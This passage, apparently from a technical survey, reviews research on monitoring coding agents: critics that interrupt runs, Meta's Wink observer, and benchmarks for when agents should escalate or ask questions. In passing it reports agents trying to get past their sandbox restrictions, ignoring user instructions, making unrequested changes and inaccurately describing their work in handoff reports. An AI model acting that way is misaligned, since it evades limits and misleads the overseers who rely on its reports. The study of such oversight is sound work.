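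When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 60%, the harness either rolled back the latest action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and appended a warning that it might lead to failure. The experiment tested each method with the critic's raw probabilities and with probabilities adjusted to match actual failure rates, for a total of four settings. An agent could take up to 15 actions and be interrupted up to three times.

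**Success rates without interruptions and with the best of the four settings**

| Benchmark | Model | Without | Best setting | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | −2.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 0.0 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | −25.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | −3.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | −30.0 |
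| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | +2.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | +0.5 |

Interruptions helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed. Even the largest gain, 2.8 points, is below the four-point minimum the experiment could reliably detect. MiniMax-M2.1's losses are far too large to be due to chance.

The critic's AUROC measures how well the critic ranks runs, not how an agent reacts to being interrupted. Part of that score may also come from detecting hard tasks rather than bad runs, as the previous section described, and the test covered only 21 tasks.

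Vasudev and colleagues attribute the differences between models to their recovery and disruption rates, but the counts in their appendix don't fit the table above. They list 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM-4.7 on HotPotQA and GAIA, which would be a clear gain, yet no setting raised the model's success rate on either benchmark. The formula is correct, but the rates for individual models are unreliable.

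None of the three benchmarks is a coding task. A small additional test used 30 issues from SWE-bench Lite, but the model wrote each patch in a single reply, so there was no long run to interrupt.

### Interruptions before anything has gone wrong

On HotPotQA, all the disruptions came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have answered correctly right away. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent knew the answer, Laurie Metcalf, but began to search after the critic interrupted it. The search led to more interruptions, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

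The critic's predictions worked little better than simple rules. Qwen-3-8B solved 57% of the HotPotQA tasks when left alone, 51% with the critic, and 54% with the critic at a better threshold. Random interruptions at the same frequency gave 49%, and interrupting only after step 5 gave 53%. But on ALFWorld, waiting removed the gain from interrupting, as late warnings left the success rate unchanged at 5.8% and late rollbacks lowered it to 4.3%.

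Coding agents rarely finish within two steps, so this kind of damage should be less common in long coding runs. The parser agent reads for seven turns before its first edit, and the no-improvement rule with *k* = 4 doesn't trigger until turn 29. An interruption is more likely to do harm late in a coding run, when the agent already has a correct patch and is only checking it.

Vasudev and colleagues calculated that even perfect prediction, interrupting only the runs that were going to fail, would have raised success on HotPotQA by only 4.0 to 7.7 points. Completing two runs and always choosing the better one would have raised it by 6.7 to 11.0 points. They recommend this alternative when *d* exceeds *r*, but it requires a second run and a way to tell which result is correct, which tests can partly provide in coding.

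### Feedback every five steps

Shubham Gandhi and colleagues introduced SWE-PRM for coding agents in 2025. A process reward model (PRM) judges the intermediate steps of a run instead of its final result. In SWE-PRM, a second model reviews the run every five steps and looks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeated steps, a misunderstood problem or inadequate testing. It then gives the agent evidence of any error and instructions for correcting it.

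Wang and colleagues reproduced SWE-PRM in 2026 to compare it with their restart system. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the supervisor, SWE-PRM raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B on SWE-bench Verified from 48.2% to 52.4%, but lowered the stronger Qwen3.6-27B's rate from 66.6% to 63.4%. Gemma 4 31B gained 0.8 points. The feedback cost 12 to 15 cents per task.

They think a weak agent benefits from a much stronger supervisor, whereas the same advice disrupts a strong agent's reasoning. This may be right, but the difference in failure rates could produce the same pattern. If SWE-PRM recovered 24% of failures and disrupted 17% of successes for both Qwen models, the formula would give almost exactly the observed gain and loss. The threshold would be a 41% failure rate, and the two models fail 52% and 33% of the time. The 24% and 17% are calculated from the results, as the reproduction didn't report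 recoveries and disruptions separately. For Gemma, the same two rates would predict a small loss instead of the small gain observed.

*Opera* (2026), which describes another critic for coding agents, has some evidence that the critic's notes lead to more recoveries in stronger models than in weaker ones, but also to more failures on tasks the models would otherwise have solved. One possible reason is that stronger models act on feedback more readily. All four models still gained overall on the runs that received notes.

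### The same agent with three critics

*Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the counts for coding that the reproduction lacks. Its critic, HiSentinel, checks every action before the harness executes it. It can allow the action, block it and suggest a correction, or pause the run to ask a person. HiSentinel sees only the earlier part of the run, but it learned to make the same judgments as a larger model that could see what happened after each action.

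In one Sphinx task, the agent was about to add a branch containing only `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing, so an unwanted warning would still have appeared. HiSentinel blocked the edit. The agent then reread the code and moved its check to an earlier point, which solved the task.

The table compares HiSentinel with SWE-PRM and with a version of the action-by-action check that had no special training. All three used a critic with 1.7 billion parameters. The agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, solved 15 of the 50 tasks without a critic.

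**Three critics on the same 50 coding tasks**

| Critic | Interruptions | Failures recovered | Successes disrupted | Failure rate needed for a gain | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-PRM | 284 | 1 of 35 | 6 of 15 | 93% | 10 |
| Untrained check of each action | 24 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 15 | 0% | 16 |
| HiSentinel | 242 | 8 of 35 | 1 of 15 | 23% | 22 |

Vasudev and colleagues argue that *r* and *d* depend mainly on the agent. In this comparison, the rates differed greatly even though the agent and tasks were the same. HiSentinel interrupted almost as often as SWE-PRM, so frequency doesn't explain the difference either. However, the comparison puts SWE-PRM at a disadvantage because it replaces the method's usual strong supervisor with a weaker 1.7-billion-parameter model.

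The results also vary a lot by chance. When Zhao and colleagues let HiSentinel reuse stored computations to save time, the agent solved 18 tasks instead of 22. The change altered only a few of the critic's decisions on identical inputs, yet it removed more than half of the gain. With the stronger agent Claude Sonnet 4.6, HiSentinel raised the success rate from 60% to 66%, only three more tasks out of 50, and increased total token use from 260,000 to 410,000 per task.

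### Small critics that give only general advice

SWE-PRM's usual supervisor is expensive, so Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters on feedback that Claude Opus 4.6 had written on other runs. A second round of training taught some of the smaller critics to prefer advice that was both correct and clear.

The critic comments every five or ten steps and may say that an approach is failing, but not which code to write. It is prompted to assume the agent is on track unless there is clear evidence otherwise, because unnecessary comments make agents second-guess themselves. After step 100 of 150, the prompt also includes how much of the budget the agent has used and an instruction to recommend submitting any useful work.

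**Tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified**

| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Best trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 29.4% |

The gains of 5.6 to 16.0 points are statistically significant for all six agents. In some cases, the critic also reduced total cost. With the 8B critic, Qwen3-Next needed fewer steps, which cut its cost from eight cents per task to three.

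All six agents failed at least 78% of the tasks on their own, so they had much more to gain than to lose from the critics. The results therefore don't show how the critics would affect an agent that already solves two thirds of its tasks.

Part of the improvement came from agents finishing their work more often. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a patch in 36.0% of its runs without a critic and 83.4% with the best critic. The reminders about the step limit probably helped, but the experiments don't separate their effect from that of the other advice.

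Zhao and colleagues tested the published 4B critic on their 50 tasks. With the critic, one agent solved 14 tasks instead of 15, and another solved 12 instead of 10. This test is too small to rule out a useful effect, but it doesn't support gains as large as those in the table.

With the original SWE-PRM prompt, the critic gives more detailed advice. When Opus 4.6 was the critic, Qwen3-32B solved 40.6% of the tasks with detailed advice and 26.8% with general advice. But under the detailed prompt, Opus was doing much of the coding, which Gandhi and colleagues call "backseat driving". In 23 of 50 tasks, the agent had copied more than 30% of the lines in its patch from the critic, compared with one task under the general prompt. A small critic is unlikely to write good patches, which is a reason to keep its advice general.

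General advice can still become repetitive. On one Django task, a trained critic commented 13 times, making similar demands, and the agent stopped acting on them. TokenEconomizer avoids this by allowing only one redirect before it ends the run.

### Wink at Meta

The benchmark studies measure whether a patch passes the tests. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied interruptions in ordinary work at Meta, where thousands of developers use coding agents in their editor. They read hundreds of runs that users had marked with "Dislike" and sorted the problems into three groups. They then used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify about 42,800 runs from five weeks of use.

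**Misbehaviour in runs at Meta**

| Group | What the agent does | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | Doesn't follow the user's instructions | 16.0% |
| Specification drift | Makes changes that the user didn't request | 6.6% |
| Reasoning problems | Gets stuck in a loop | 5.2% |
| Tool call failures | Keeps calling tools incorrectly or ignores their errors | 14.0% |
| Any of these | – | 29.2% |

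Some runs had more than one problem. The loop category includes repeated edits to the same file, so the parser run would probably belong there. Most of the problems Wink checks for are unrelated to stagnation. Newer models don't necessarily loop less. Claude Opus 4.5 followed instructions better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but got stuck in loops in 3.6% of its runs, compared with 2.2% for Sonnet.

Wink's observer is a language model that reads the run at fixed intervals, such as every five steps, while the agent keeps working. After each of the agent's actions, the harness checks whether the observer has finished. If the observer has found a problem, the harness adds a message that the user doesn't see, with instructions on what to do and avoid. In one case, a developer had asked the agent to use a particular code review tool, but the agent began reading the changes itself. The harness added a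 message with the tool's name and settings, and the agent then used the tool.

The agent doesn't wait for the observer, so the observer adds no delay for the user. But its message can arrive late, sometimes after the agent has already corrected itself.

### What happened after Wink's messages

Nanda and colleagues examined 10,554 runs in which Wink sent at least one message. Another model read the next 15 steps and decided whether the problem had stopped and the agent was making progress. By this measure, agents recovered in 90.9% of the runs with one message and 79.1% of those with several. For reasoning problems, the rates were 94.3% and 73.8%.

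These recovery rates don't show how many agents would have recovered without a message. A separate test gives a better idea, because the observer checked for problems in every run but sent messages in only some. It found misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks in runs without messages and 15.1% in runs with them, a reduction of less than a fifth. Messages can't prevent the first problem in a run, so some difference from the recovery rates is expected, but many of the agents probably would have recovered anyway.

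Four members of the team labelled the causes of failure in a random sample of the unsuccessful cases. The agent ignored the instructions in 37% of them and ended the task too early in another 22%. A message could conceivably make ending early more likely. Other causes included faulty tools and difficult merge conflicts.

The strongest evidence comes from a 15-day live A/B test in which half of the traffic used Wink. With Wink, sessions used 5.3% fewer tokens and engineers had to intervene 4.2% fewer times. The share of failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. Agents also spent 4.3% less time on each session, but this could be due to chance (*p* = 0.073).

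These averages include sessions in which Wink sent no message, so the effect on sessions where it did may have been larger. It is unclear whether the token count includes the observer's own use. The results don't show whether the agents completed more tasks correctly. Fewer interventions by engineers are a good sign, but an engineer might also intervene less after giving up on a session.

### Why Wink's results look better

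Wink sends a message after it finds a specific problem in the run, whereas the critic in the Vasudev experiments interrupts when it predicts failure, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. With Qwen-3-8B, the critic used all three permitted interruptions on 78 of 100 HotPotQA tasks.

A more selective trigger changes the calculation. Let *q* be the share of interrupted runs that would have failed, which the previous section called precision, and let *r*ₐ and *d*ₐ be the recovery and disruption rates among interrupted runs only. Interrupting them helps if

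*q* > *d*ₐ/(*r*ₐ + *d*ₐ).

A more accurate monitor helps by increasing *q*, but accuracy alone isn't enough. At FailFast's 25% setting, *q* was 59%, just above the 58% threshold for restarting from scratch, which explains why Wang and colleagues gained only one solved run that way. Keeping the old code as an optional patch lowered the threshold to 23%.

The messages also differ in that a warning that an action may lead to failure gives the agent nothing to correct, while Wink can identify which tool argument is wrong. But a longer message isn't necessarily better. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached without interruptions. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The explanation might have helped more if it had come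 from a model that could identify the error.

Meta's figures don't include the base failure rate, *p*, so its role is harder to judge. The 29.2% of runs with misbehaviour can't be used as *p*, because an agent can make a mistake and still finish the task, or fail without any of the listed problems. Runs that trigger a message probably fail more often than average, which would favour Wink.

The two studies also measure different outcomes. An agent can stop looping, use fewer tokens and still submit a wrong patch. This happened with the untrained 4B critic and GPT-OSS-120B. The share of runs without three identical commands in a row rose from 94.2% to 99.2%, and every run ended with a submission, but the share of solved tasks fell from 20.4% to 16.8%. That critic would have looked useful by Wink's measures. Wink may well have helped developers complete more work, but its results don't rule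 out a similar drop in solved tasks.

### A pilot for a coding agent

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching on interruptions. On coding tasks, a pilot of that size can detect large effects. If HiSentinel's interruptions had been equally likely to recover a task and to disrupt one, a split at least as uneven as eight tasks to one would occur only about 4% of the time. A split at least as uneven as four tasks to one would occur 38% of the time, so a four-to-one result would not be enough to tell whether interrupting helps or harms.

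Teams can seldom run every task twice in ordinary work. A harness can instead send a message after a random half of its alarms and only record the other half, much as Meta did in its separate test. Suppose the no-improvement rule triggers in 200 runs, and 35 of the 100 runs left alone succeed, compared with 45 of the 100 that get a message. The message seems to raise the success rate by 10 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 23. Reliably detecting a 10-point gain would take roughly 370 runs in each group.

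The harness can make each interruption less risky. At turn 29 of the parser run, it could send the agent a message saying that the errors have alternated between A and B since turn 9 and that the number of failures has not dropped below the four at turn 13. The message could also request a direct test of the suspected function before the next edit. If the alarm is wrong, the agent loses a turn or two but keeps its edits. If the new approach makes things worse, the agent can return to a saved copy of the code.

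## Handing a stuck task to a human

A message can prompt an agent to try a different approach, but the agent needs a person to unlock a folder or clarify a vague requirement. Escalation means pausing or ending the run and handing the task to someone with a report. That person may end up doing work the agent could have done if the escalation comes too early, or taking over a long run that achieved nothing if it comes too late.

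### The turn at which the agent has seen enough

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImpasseBench, a benchmark that measures this timing. The benchmark takes 102 repair tasks from ten Python projects and adds faults to the agent's environment. The bugs remain solvable, but the faults interfere with fixing them. The twelve faults fall into four categories, each calling for a different response.

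**The faults in ImpasseBench**

| Category | Faults | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Read-only disk, full disk, unreadable source code, write-protected source code, missing dependency, sandbox lost early | Check for a way to recover, then ask for help |
| Limits on testing | Unreadable tests, damaged Python installation, sandbox lost after an edit | Save the useful edits and say what is untested |
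| Temporary | A Git command fails once, the sandbox fails twice | Try again and continue |
| Mismatch | The reported bug is already gone | Check, then report the mismatch |

The sandbox is the isolated environment where the agent's commands run. Eight model configurations from five families attempted the tasks both without faults and with every applicable fault, with a limit of 80 turns. Each combination ran once with the basic tools and once with an added tool for escalating to a human. This produced 19,371 usable runs.

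For each lasting fault, Chen and colleagues wrote a card that lists the evidence an agent needs before it can conclude that it is blocked. A program compares the card with the agent's commands and their outputs, and marks the first turn at which the evidence is complete, called *t*\*. If the source code is write-protected, the agent must have seen a write fail and either seen that the files belong to the administrator or been refused when it tried to change their permissions. For a read-only disk, one error message is enough because it includes the cause. A lost sandbox requires three connection errors in a row, because the temporary version of that fault clears after two.

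An agent gives up too early if it hands over before *t*\*, and persists too long if it keeps working well past *t*\*. A fixed turn limit can't distinguish these mistakes, because some runs reach the fault much sooner than others. Temporary faults have no *t*\*, so an agent that hands over without retrying has always given up too early.

### Enough evidence by turn 8

With the basic tools, agents gathered sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs on persistent faults, but 33.5% still used all 80 turns. In the runs that Chen and colleagues could compare with and without the escalation tool, the agents had complete evidence after an average of 7.5 turns. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and only one run in five ended within ten turns of *t*\*.

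The escalation tool came with an instruction to use it for lasting problems that the agent can't solve itself. In the same comparison, the tool reduced the share of runs that reached the limit from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the number of calls after *t*\* to 17.5. The agents didn't find the evidence any sooner, so the tool changed only what they did after finding it. Some persisting runs also tried to get past their restrictions, and this share fell from 3.89% to 0.68%.

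The effect depended heavily on the model.

**Runs on persistent faults, by model**

| Model | Solved without a fault | Reached the limit, basic tools | Reached the limit, with escalation tool | Escalated when possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% |
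| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Four of the eight models account for nearly all the exhausted budgets. Coding skill doesn't explain the difference, since the two strongest and the two weakest models almost never reached the limit. The Qwen models stopped because they tended to submit their work marked as unverified. All the models could do this with the basic tools, so the ones that persisted already had an honest way to stop. The experiment doesn't show whether the tool itself or the accompanying instruction led them to use one.

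The tool rarely made agents give up too early. On persistent faults, the share of runs that ended before *t*\* fell from 1.34% to 0.85%. But on the temporary sandbox fault, the agent escalated in ten of 816 runs, nine with GPT-5.6 Terra and one with Kimi K2.5. All ten submitted an empty patch and failed. In another 14 runs, the same two models met this fault in the same way, through a failed call to the file editor, but kept working. All 14 produced a patch, and eight passed the tests.

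### A reminder for a model that doesn't ask

Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the tool, so Chen and colleagues added a monitor to the harness. The monitor looks for combinations of evidence about the same file, such as a refused write, an owner other than the agent and a refused permission change. When it finds one, it adds a reminder to review what work is still possible and a report template prefilled with the errors and attempted commands. The agent decides what to do next.

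The evaluation covered 102 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with five persistent faults each, for 510 runs with the monitor's reminders and 510 without. If the agent escalated, a script repaired the environment and the agent continued with its remaining turns. The reminders raised the share of runs that escalated from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the share that solved the task after the repair from 7.6% to 21.8%.

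More than half of the gain came from tasks with write-protected source code, where the number solved rose from 2 to 43 out of 102. When the sandbox was lost, the number solved fell from 32 to 26. This drop is probably due to chance, because the monitor sends no reminders about connection errors. It ignores them because repeated errors don't show whether the connection will come back.

The script was also an ideal helper because it responded immediately and always fixed the right problem. A person might take an hour to notice the request, or might fix the wrong permission.

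Chen and colleagues decided in advance that, to show the monitor did no harm on tasks without a fault, the solve rate had to be at least as high with the monitor as without it, and the data had to rule out a loss of more than three percentage points. The monitor failed both conditions. The solve rate was 49.0% with it and 50.3% without it, and the data could not rule out a loss of 10.7 points. However, the monitor sent no reminders on any of those tasks, so it can't have caused the difference.

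### A read-only disk and a failing test

These results may not carry over to an agent whose edits don't converge. One error message is enough to show that a disk is read-only and will stay that way until someone with the necessary rights changes it. No turn of the parser run is as conclusive, because after the fourth, sixth or ninth edit, the next one could still have fixed the bug. Nobody could therefore write a card that specifies when the evidence is complete.

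In ImpasseBench, the escalation tool helped less when the fault was less clear-cut. With write-protected source code, it raised the share of runs with a suitable ending from 17.9% to 72.9%. With a missing dependency, which an agent can sometimes work around, the share fell from 43.9% to 39.8%. It stayed at about 37% with a damaged Python installation and rose only from 12.1% to 14.8% with unreadable tests.

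Repeated test failures, like the connection errors that the monitor doesn't act on, don't by themselves show that a problem is permanent. For the parser run, a harness has to estimate the agent's remaining chance of success and decide whether it is low enough to justify a person's time.

### Missing and contradictory requirements

An agent can also be stuck because it lacks a piece of information, which is harder to notice than a refused write. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 150 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 150 database tasks from another benchmark, and created three to five gaps in each. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing details, such as the value a parser should return when it fails. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictory requirements. The agent can't find the answers in the project or guess them, and it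 needs all of them to solve the task.

The agent can put questions to a simulated person. A language model compares each question with the list of gaps and returns the answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about. The score, Ask-F1, is

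2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Ask-F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

**Results on the software tasks of HiL-Bench**

| Model | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 57% | 24% | 33% |
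| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 52% | 27% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 48% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 26% | 35% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 15% | 27% | 35% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 32% | 43% | 55% | 48% |

A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts passes. The success rates are low partly because missing one gap fails an attempt. An agent with an independent 35% chance of finding each gap would find all four gaps in a task only 1.5% of the time. With GPT-5.5's recall of 55%, it would find all four 9% of the time.

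A better Ask-F1 doesn't guarantee more solved tasks. GPT-5.4 had a higher Ask-F1 than Claude Opus 4.6 but solved fewer tasks, perhaps because an agent also has to use the answers correctly. Small differences in success rates mean little, because the leaderboard on Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page gives margins of error of roughly three to five points even when it combines all 300 tasks.

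On ImpasseBench, nearly all the agents found the evidence but many failed to act on it, so an escalation tool helped a lot. On HiL-Bench, the agents had from the start a tool for asking questions but missed most of the gaps. *CONTRA* (2026), which describes a method for finding necessary questions, also reports that coding agents often miss them when the model decides whether to ask.

Asking everything before the work starts wouldn't solve this, because most of the gaps become visible only once the agent is working. When Trinh and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 read the descriptions of the database tasks without inspecting the databases, its recall fell from 61% to 11%.

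The parser run could also be stuck because two tests contradict each other. If one test expects the parser to keep quotation marks and another expects it to remove them from the same input, no edit to the parser can make both pass. The person who wrote the tests could say within a minute which behavior they intended.

### Training an agent to ask

Trinh and colleagues then trained the open model Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. During training, the model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the run, it also received a bonus equal to the share of gaps it had found. With the points for individual questions alone, asking raises the expected score whenever a question has more than a 25% chance of targeting a gap. The bonus lowers this threshold further, so the training favours asking when in doubt.

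*HiL-Bench*, a blog post by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) about the same work, reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on the database tasks and 17 on the software tasks, and that the model solved more tasks. After training only on database tasks, the model also asked better questions on software tasks, which suggests that it had learned more than the typical gaps of one field. However, each test used only 30 tasks, and the simulated person answered instantly and never lost patience. The results therefore show that a model can learn to find gaps, but not that people would welcome the number of questions it asks.

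### What the report should contain

The person who takes over needs more than a notice that the agent is stuck. OPENDEV's approval pause, for example, mentions only the repeated call. The reports in ImpasseBench have fields for the category of the problem, a summary, evidence, attempts, the reason the agent can't continue, the requested action and the condition for resuming. In one report, Gemini 3.5 Flash requested write access to a folder and wrote that work could resume once the agent's account had that access.

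Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 of these reports. Nearly all fully specified the blocker, the request and the condition for resuming, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress and verification. The form has no field for progress, which probably explains much of the gap. The model rated 74.1% of the reports as sufficient for someone to start work. No people checked the ratings. GPT-5.6 Terra also gave its own reports the best scores, although it didn't know which model had written each report.

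A report for a coding task should therefore also cover the state of the code and what the agent has verified. The table shows such a report, written at turn 41 of the parser run.

**Handoff report for the parser run (constructed example)**

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Blocker | Five of the original six tests still fail after nine edits to parser.py. The cause is unknown. |
| Evidence | Failures after each edit: 6, 4, 5, 4, 6, 4, 5, 4, 5. No new best since turn 13. The parser alternates between rejecting valid input and returning a wrong value. |
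| Attempts | Edits 2, 4, 6 and 8 made the parser more lenient, and edits 3, 5, 7 and 9 made it stricter. The agent has not tested any function directly or looked for a fault outside parser.py. |
| State of the code | The current version fails five tests. A saved copy from turn 13 fails four. Only parser.py has changed. |
| Verified | Only the results of the six tests. The agent has not run the full test suite on any version. |
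| Help needed | For one failing test, confirm the expected value and say exactly what input the parser should receive from the rest of the program. |
| Condition for resuming | Either a corrected test, or a direct test of one function that fails on the original code. |

The request is the hardest part to write. An agent facing a locked folder can state what it needs, but the parser agent hasn't identified the cause of its problem. "Please fix the parser" would hand over the whole job. Answering the request in the table takes a few minutes and shows whether the cause is a wrong test, wrong input from another component or a fault in the parser itself.

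The harness can fill in the evidence, the attempts, the state of the code and the test results from its own records. This leaves less room for mistakes, because agents don't always describe their work accurately. With the monitor's reminders and templates, 217 runs escalated, but only 108 met a stricter standard, which required that the quoted errors had occurred, that the agent had made the attempts it listed, and that it had no useful work left to do. Without the reminders, 83 runs escalated and none met that standard.

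### When asking is worth a person's time

Whether to ask depends on what the person's help adds and what it costs. Let *p*ₐ be the chance that the agent will solve the task alone and *p*ₕ the chance that it will do so with help. *V* is the value of a solved task, *H* the cost of the person's time, and *C* the computing cost that asking saves. The agent should ask if

(*p*ₕ − *p*ₐ) · *V* > *H* − *C*.

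Equivalently, it should ask if its chance of success alone is below

*p*ₕ − (*H* − *C*)/*V*.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a threshold of the same form for handing a task to a stronger model.

Suppose the parser run has triggered the no-improvement rule at turn 29. The fix is worth $200, and the agent has a 20% chance of succeeding alone and an 80% chance with help. An engineer who costs $90 an hour needs 20 minutes, so *H* is $30. If the agent continued alone to turn 80, the model would process another 6.0 million tokens. With help, it might need only ten more turns, or 0.8 million tokens. At an assumed average price of 50 cents per million tokens, asking saves about $2.60 in tokens. Help raises the expected value by $120, well above its net cost of $27.40, so the agent should ask.

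The table changes one or more of these invented numbers at a time. All rows use a compute saving of about $2.60, although handing off a task the agent is likely to complete would probably save less, because the agent would have finished sooner.

**The escalation rule with different numbers (constructed example)**

| Situation | Chance alone | Chance with help | Value | Expected gain | Net cost | Ask? |
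|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser run at turn 29 | 20% | 80% | $200 | $120 | $27.40 | Yes |
| The fix is worth less | 20% | 80% | $40 | $24 | $27.40 | No |
| The agent is likely to recover | 70% | 80% | $200 | $20 | $27.40 | No |
| The report is poor and the engineer needs 50 minutes | 20% | 80% | $200 | $120 | $72.40 | Yes |
| Read-only disk, repaired in two minutes | 0% | 60% | $40 | $24 | $0.40 | Yes |

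A read-only disk is an easy case because the agent can't succeed alone and the repair is quick. The decision about the parser depends mostly on the agent's chance of succeeding alone, which is the hardest number to estimate. With the original numbers, the harness should ask a human if that chance is below about 66%. If it estimates 70% when the true chance is 20%, it won't ask, and the mistake costs about $93 on average. The reverse error leads to an unnecessary request and loses about $7.

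Shaikh also finds that the accuracy of this estimate matters more than a cleverer decision rule, and that confident but wrong estimates do the most damage. Agents tend to underestimate how much work remains, so their own forecasts are a poor basis for the estimate. A harness can instead look up how often earlier runs succeeded after the same alarm. To estimate the chance of success with human help, it needs records of what happened after earlier handoffs.

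The formula compares asking now with never asking, but the agent could also wait for another test result. In the parser run, the next one comes four turns later and costs about 14 cents in tokens. Waiting saves money on average if the next edit has more than about a 0.5% chance of finishing the job and avoiding the $30 cost of the engineer. Counting only money, an agent should therefore nearly always try once more, but the main drawback of waiting is usually the delay. An agent working overnight can keep trying for longer than one whose user needs the fix before a meeting.

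When a run uses a lot of compute, the money saved can be enough to justify asking a human for help. If Codex had asked Albergotti after spending the first $50, he could have avoided about $450 of further charges. That is worth more than an hour of most people's time, so asking would have been worthwhile even if his answer had not helped the agent.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested a rule that weighs the expected benefit of a question against the burden it places on the user. The rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. None of these tasks involves a long series of code edits and tests.

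### One person and several agents

The burden of asking a person for help varies, because each question also interrupts other work and delays the answers to other agents. Suppose an engineer supervises ten agents that each complete five runs a day, and one run in five escalates. At 20 minutes each, the ten daily handoffs take three hours and 20 minutes. An escalation threshold that makes sense for one agent could therefore produce enough handoffs across ten agents to fill nearly half the engineer's working day.

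Direct evidence on how engineers cope with frequent questions from agents is scarce. In its test of Wink, Meta counted how often engineers had to intervene but did not measure the burden of each intervention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) mentions an internal study at Anthropic in which employees dealt with competing requests from agents and built tools to sort them. This suggests that the requests had become a burden but doesn't show how large it was.

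Their own mathematical model assigns separate penalties to delay, searching, notifying the person and getting the answer. They prove that no method that ranks each question on its own always finds the best order. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it reduced the total penalty by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the chance of finding the information without help is known, neither of which holds for a bug with an unknown cause.

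A harness can also limit the number of questions an agent asks. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents an interruption budget and adds a penalty for questions the agent could have answered itself, such as one about a price shown on the page. People value their attention differently, so the paper calculates the value of attention at which two policies are equally good. Suppose one setting solves 60 of 100 tasks with 100 questions and another solves 55 with 40. The first needs 12 more questions for each extra task it solves. If a solved task is worth $120, the first setting is better for anyone who would answer a question for less than $10.

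An agent can also keep working while it waits for an answer. In the model by Wang, Liu and Wang, the agent does this and withdraws its question if it finds the answer first. An agent with other work to do can therefore benefit from asking earlier. In the parser run, the agent could send its question at turn 29 and test the suspected function directly while it waits. If the test reveals the cause, the engineer doesn't have to answer.
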